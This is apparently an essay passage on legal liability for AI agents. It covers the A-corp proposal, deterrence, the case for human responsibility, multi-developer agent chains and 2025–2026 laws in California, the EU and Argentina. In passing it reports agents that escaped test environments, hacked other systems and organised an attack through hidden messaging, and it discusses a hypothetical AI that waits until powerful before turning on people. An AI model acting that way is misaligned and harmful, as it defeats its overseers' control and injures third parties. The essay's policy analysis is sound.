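The proposal works only if AIs change what they do when a company faces a penalty. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already respond to incentives, as when an agent on a slow computer moves its work to the cloud. They also built an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. These examples make it plausible that an agent will respond to a penalty it knows about, but they are weaker evidence that it will respond to the prospect of a court judgment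 long after the act.

Suppose that a wrong would advance an agent's goal by an amount worth $g$. The company would lose $F$ if a court found it liable, which happens with probability $q$. Let $s$ be the share of that loss that affects anything the agent still needs. The penalty deters the agent if

$$q\,s\,F > g$$

If $g$ is $10,000, $F$ is $100,000 and $q$ is one half, $s$ has to be above 0.2. A subagent that only wants to finish a report by Friday doesn't need the money a court will take next spring, so its $s$ is zero and no fine is large enough to deter it. A manager that expects to run the company for years has an $s$ close to 1.

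Penalties would therefore work mainly through managers, which would have to restrain the agents below them. But an AI manager could have as much trouble monitoring its subagents as a human principal does. Arbel and colleagues answer that AIs may know their own goals better than people do, and are fast and numerous enough to watch one another. That may be so, but an AI manager could also make the same mistakes as the copies it checks.

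Penalties also don't deter anyone who has nothing left to lose. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a person who has no money to take. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments in July 2026 were in a similar position because they thought they had already spoiled their chances. A company close to bankruptcy might take the same sort of risk.

The argument from selection is persuasive about internal theft, since a company whose managers steal from each other probably won't last. But selection favors companies that make money, so a coherent company that profits from fraud will survive unless the expected penalties exceed the profits. Selection also takes time. Companies often survive for years with feuding departments, and a badly run company can do a lot of harm before it fails.

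Agents with the same goal could also control several companies. If the agents only need one of the companies to succeed, the middle column of the twins' table applies again, with Anna Ltd and Betty Ltd in place of the twins. One company could take the risks while the other kept the money. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each company costs money, and that large firms don't create a subsidiary for every customer. But people do set up chains of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible, so courts would have to check whether separately registered companies are under common control.

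The biggest gap concerns people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as pedestrians and neighbours. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't protect them. A bank can refuse an agent that has no certificate, but an agent that breaks into a network through a router with a default password has no reason to present one. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs that act in public to be registered, require businesses to check the registration, and penalise businesses that don't. Such rules would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power, but its victims would still have to find out who had sent it.

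### Three objections and the replies

Arbel and colleagues consider the complaint that they treat software as if it had fears and desires. They reply that their argument depends only on behaviour, because a penalty works if the agent avoids it, whether or not the agent feels anything. This seems right, but it leaves open whether particular models do avoid penalties, which researchers can test.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it became powerful and then turn on people, and that owning a company would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would want resources in any case, and that a registered company's assets are visible and can be confiscated by a court. They add that an AI that can prosper lawfully has less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would help to stop one that did. The argument about assets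 is stronger than the one about other A-corps, which might join a rebellion if they would all gain from it, but even so, a penalty can't deter an AI that expects nobody to be left to enforce it.

The remaining objection is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy and leave people with little say in it. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, pay the money to people who lose their jobs, and limit how large an A-corp may grow. This assumes that voters would keep control of governments whose economies depended on A-corps.

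### The case for keeping responsibility with people

Other writers would rather not give AIs a legal identity. Jack Balkin holds that only people's rights and duties are at issue, and his essay with Ian Ayres describes AI systems in its title as "risky agents without intentions". According to Arbel and colleagues, Maarten Herbosch considers how to hold human principals liable for their agents' harms. He argues that legal personhood is less attractive because agents are still limited and need constant human consultation. Lynn LoPucki would ban companies run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mainly for crime.

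Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

The July 2026 attack undermines Herbosch's argument about human consultation, since the agents organised it without any. But the case for human responsibility doesn't depend on that argument, because people still decide how many agents to run, what the agents can reach, and whether anyone reads the logs. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had traced unusual activity to agents exchanging messages through the test environment, and had let the run continue. A penalty for the agents would not have changed that decision, but the prospect of a penalty for the company might have.

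Holding the agents responsible could also give their owner less reason to be careful. Suppose someone puts $1 million into an A-corp whose agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $50 million of damage. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would remove the risk, and it is worth buying because the expected damage is $500,000 a year. But the owner can lose only the $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000 a year, so the owner has a reason to skip the safeguard and let strangers bear the risk.

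Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability at first, partly because it would encourage people to register. They note that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little money, and say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. A law could also require each A-corp to carry insurance against the harm it might do. The owner in the example would then pay premiums that reflected the risk.

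Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, disputes that people could hide behind a responsible AI. She argues that lawmakers construct responsibility, so they can make both the AI and the people behind it answer for the same act. The law already treats employees and employers this way. Her reply shows that holding a swarm responsible need not let anyone escape. But people could still escape, because a legislature has to write the rule that holds both responsible, and companies would lobby for one that didn't.

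Waltermann also describes a gap in liability that worries both camps. Under German contract law as she described it in 2021, a software agent can't be liable for breaking a contract because it has no legal capacity to act. If the operator can show that it broke no duty of its own, the other party bears the loss.

The traditional common law rule on straying cattle suggests a way to close that gap without making AIs responsible. A cow can't break the law, but its owner had to pay for the crops it ate next door, however good the fence was. A similar rule for AI agents would compensate victims even when the owner had been careful. Arbel and colleagues would object that paying for harm doesn't help an owner prevent it. But owners who pay for every accident have a reason to run fewer agents and to use them where accidents cost less.

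At present this side has the stronger argument. People and companies have assets and are known to respond to lawsuits, while nobody has yet shown that AI managers would. The argument for thick identity would be stronger if someone showed that penalties imposed on a lasting unit change how agents behave, and if the agents' owners could do little to control them.

### When no company controls the whole

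Making the developer, the deployer or the user pay is simplest when one company is all three, as OpenAI was in July 2026. Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a harder case. An agent built by company X passes a job to an agent built by company Y, which calls one built by company Z. Each agent works as designed, but together they cause harm. No human chose that combination, because the first agent picked the others while it was working.

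Srinivasan finds that the usual doctrines don't fit this case well:

- Product liability distinguishes the maker of a component from the company that assembles the product. Here an agent did the assembling, with parts its developer may never have heard of.
- An employer's liability requires a principal who authorised the work. Y's agent took its instructions from X's agent, and the user may not have known that Y was involved.
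- Joint liability could apply to all three companies, but the victim would have to show what each contributed. Few systems record what passed between agents at each step.

She suggests that legislators choose among three rules. Suppose the damage is $900,000, that X was 20 per cent at fault, Y 30 per cent and Z 50 per cent, and that Z has gone bankrupt:

| Rule | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|
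| Joint and several liability: each company owes the whole sum | $900,000 from X or Y |
| Proportional fault: each company owes its own share | $180,000 from X and $270,000 from Y |
| Presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent | $900,000 from X, unless X shows that another company was to blame |

Proportional fault sounds the fairest, but it leaves the victim to bear Z's half of the loss. It also needs the most evidence, since a court can't work out the percentages of fault without a record of the handovers. Joint and several liability protects the victim, but a small company might have to pay for the mistakes of a much larger one.

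The presumption is the easiest to apply, and it gives X a good reason to keep records, which it needs to clear itself. But it could initially blame the wrong party. In the version of the home-network story where GPT-7 and the Qwen agents set a trap for Claude, Anthropic would be presumed responsible. The presumption also wouldn't help when no agent is in charge, such as when agents take turns editing a shared file.

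Srinivasan would also require companies to log every handover and give each agent an identity that can be traced to its developer. The A-corp would let people trace an agent to an owner instead. A victim may need both, because the fault could lie in how one party built the agent or how another used it.

### Laws and proposals in late 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Arbel and colleagues complain that the law does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when a system has millions of instances and creates subagents. The omission may not matter much for this law, since the same developer is responsible whichever instance or subagent evaded control. It would matter if the subagents ran on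 another company's model.

Another Californian law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims can therefore still seek damages from all of them, but as Srinivasan observes, the law does not settle how several companies should divide those damages.

In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was not law as of 4 December. Under such a rule, a victim who knew whose model did the harm would not need to find out which instance did it or whether that instance was acting alone. The rule would be harder to enforce if the model came from a foreign company and ran on a stranger's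 computer.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act holds the provider of a general-purpose model responsible, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act could fail to cover the best-documented case so far of many agents doing harm together.

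Argentina has come closest to giving AI-run companies their own legal form. Its government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026, the law firm Marval reports in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would allow AI agents to run companies, with or without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human representative to sign certain documents, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The company's administrator would answer for deliberate harm and abuse of authority, Fossaceca writes in *Algocracia y DAO*.

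*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses a bill that would make a company pay for harm its AI agents caused. Arbel and colleagues approve of that rule but think victims would struggle to use it. The bill would require such a company to put "Automatizada" in its name, which they call "A label, not a leash". It would not create the registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners that would show victims which company's agents had harmed them.

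El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that in August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in Argentina's Senate, announced a concession that would rule out companies with no human involvement. A natural or legal person would have to take responsibility for the automated systems. But in late September, experts told the news agency EFE that the bill would still make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

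The words "or legal person" are important because a company is a legal person too. If an automated company could name a shell company with no money as the responsible party, a victim could sue the shell but would collect nothing from it. A separate Argentine bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, includes identifying companies' real owners among its aims, which would at least show the victim who was behind the shell.
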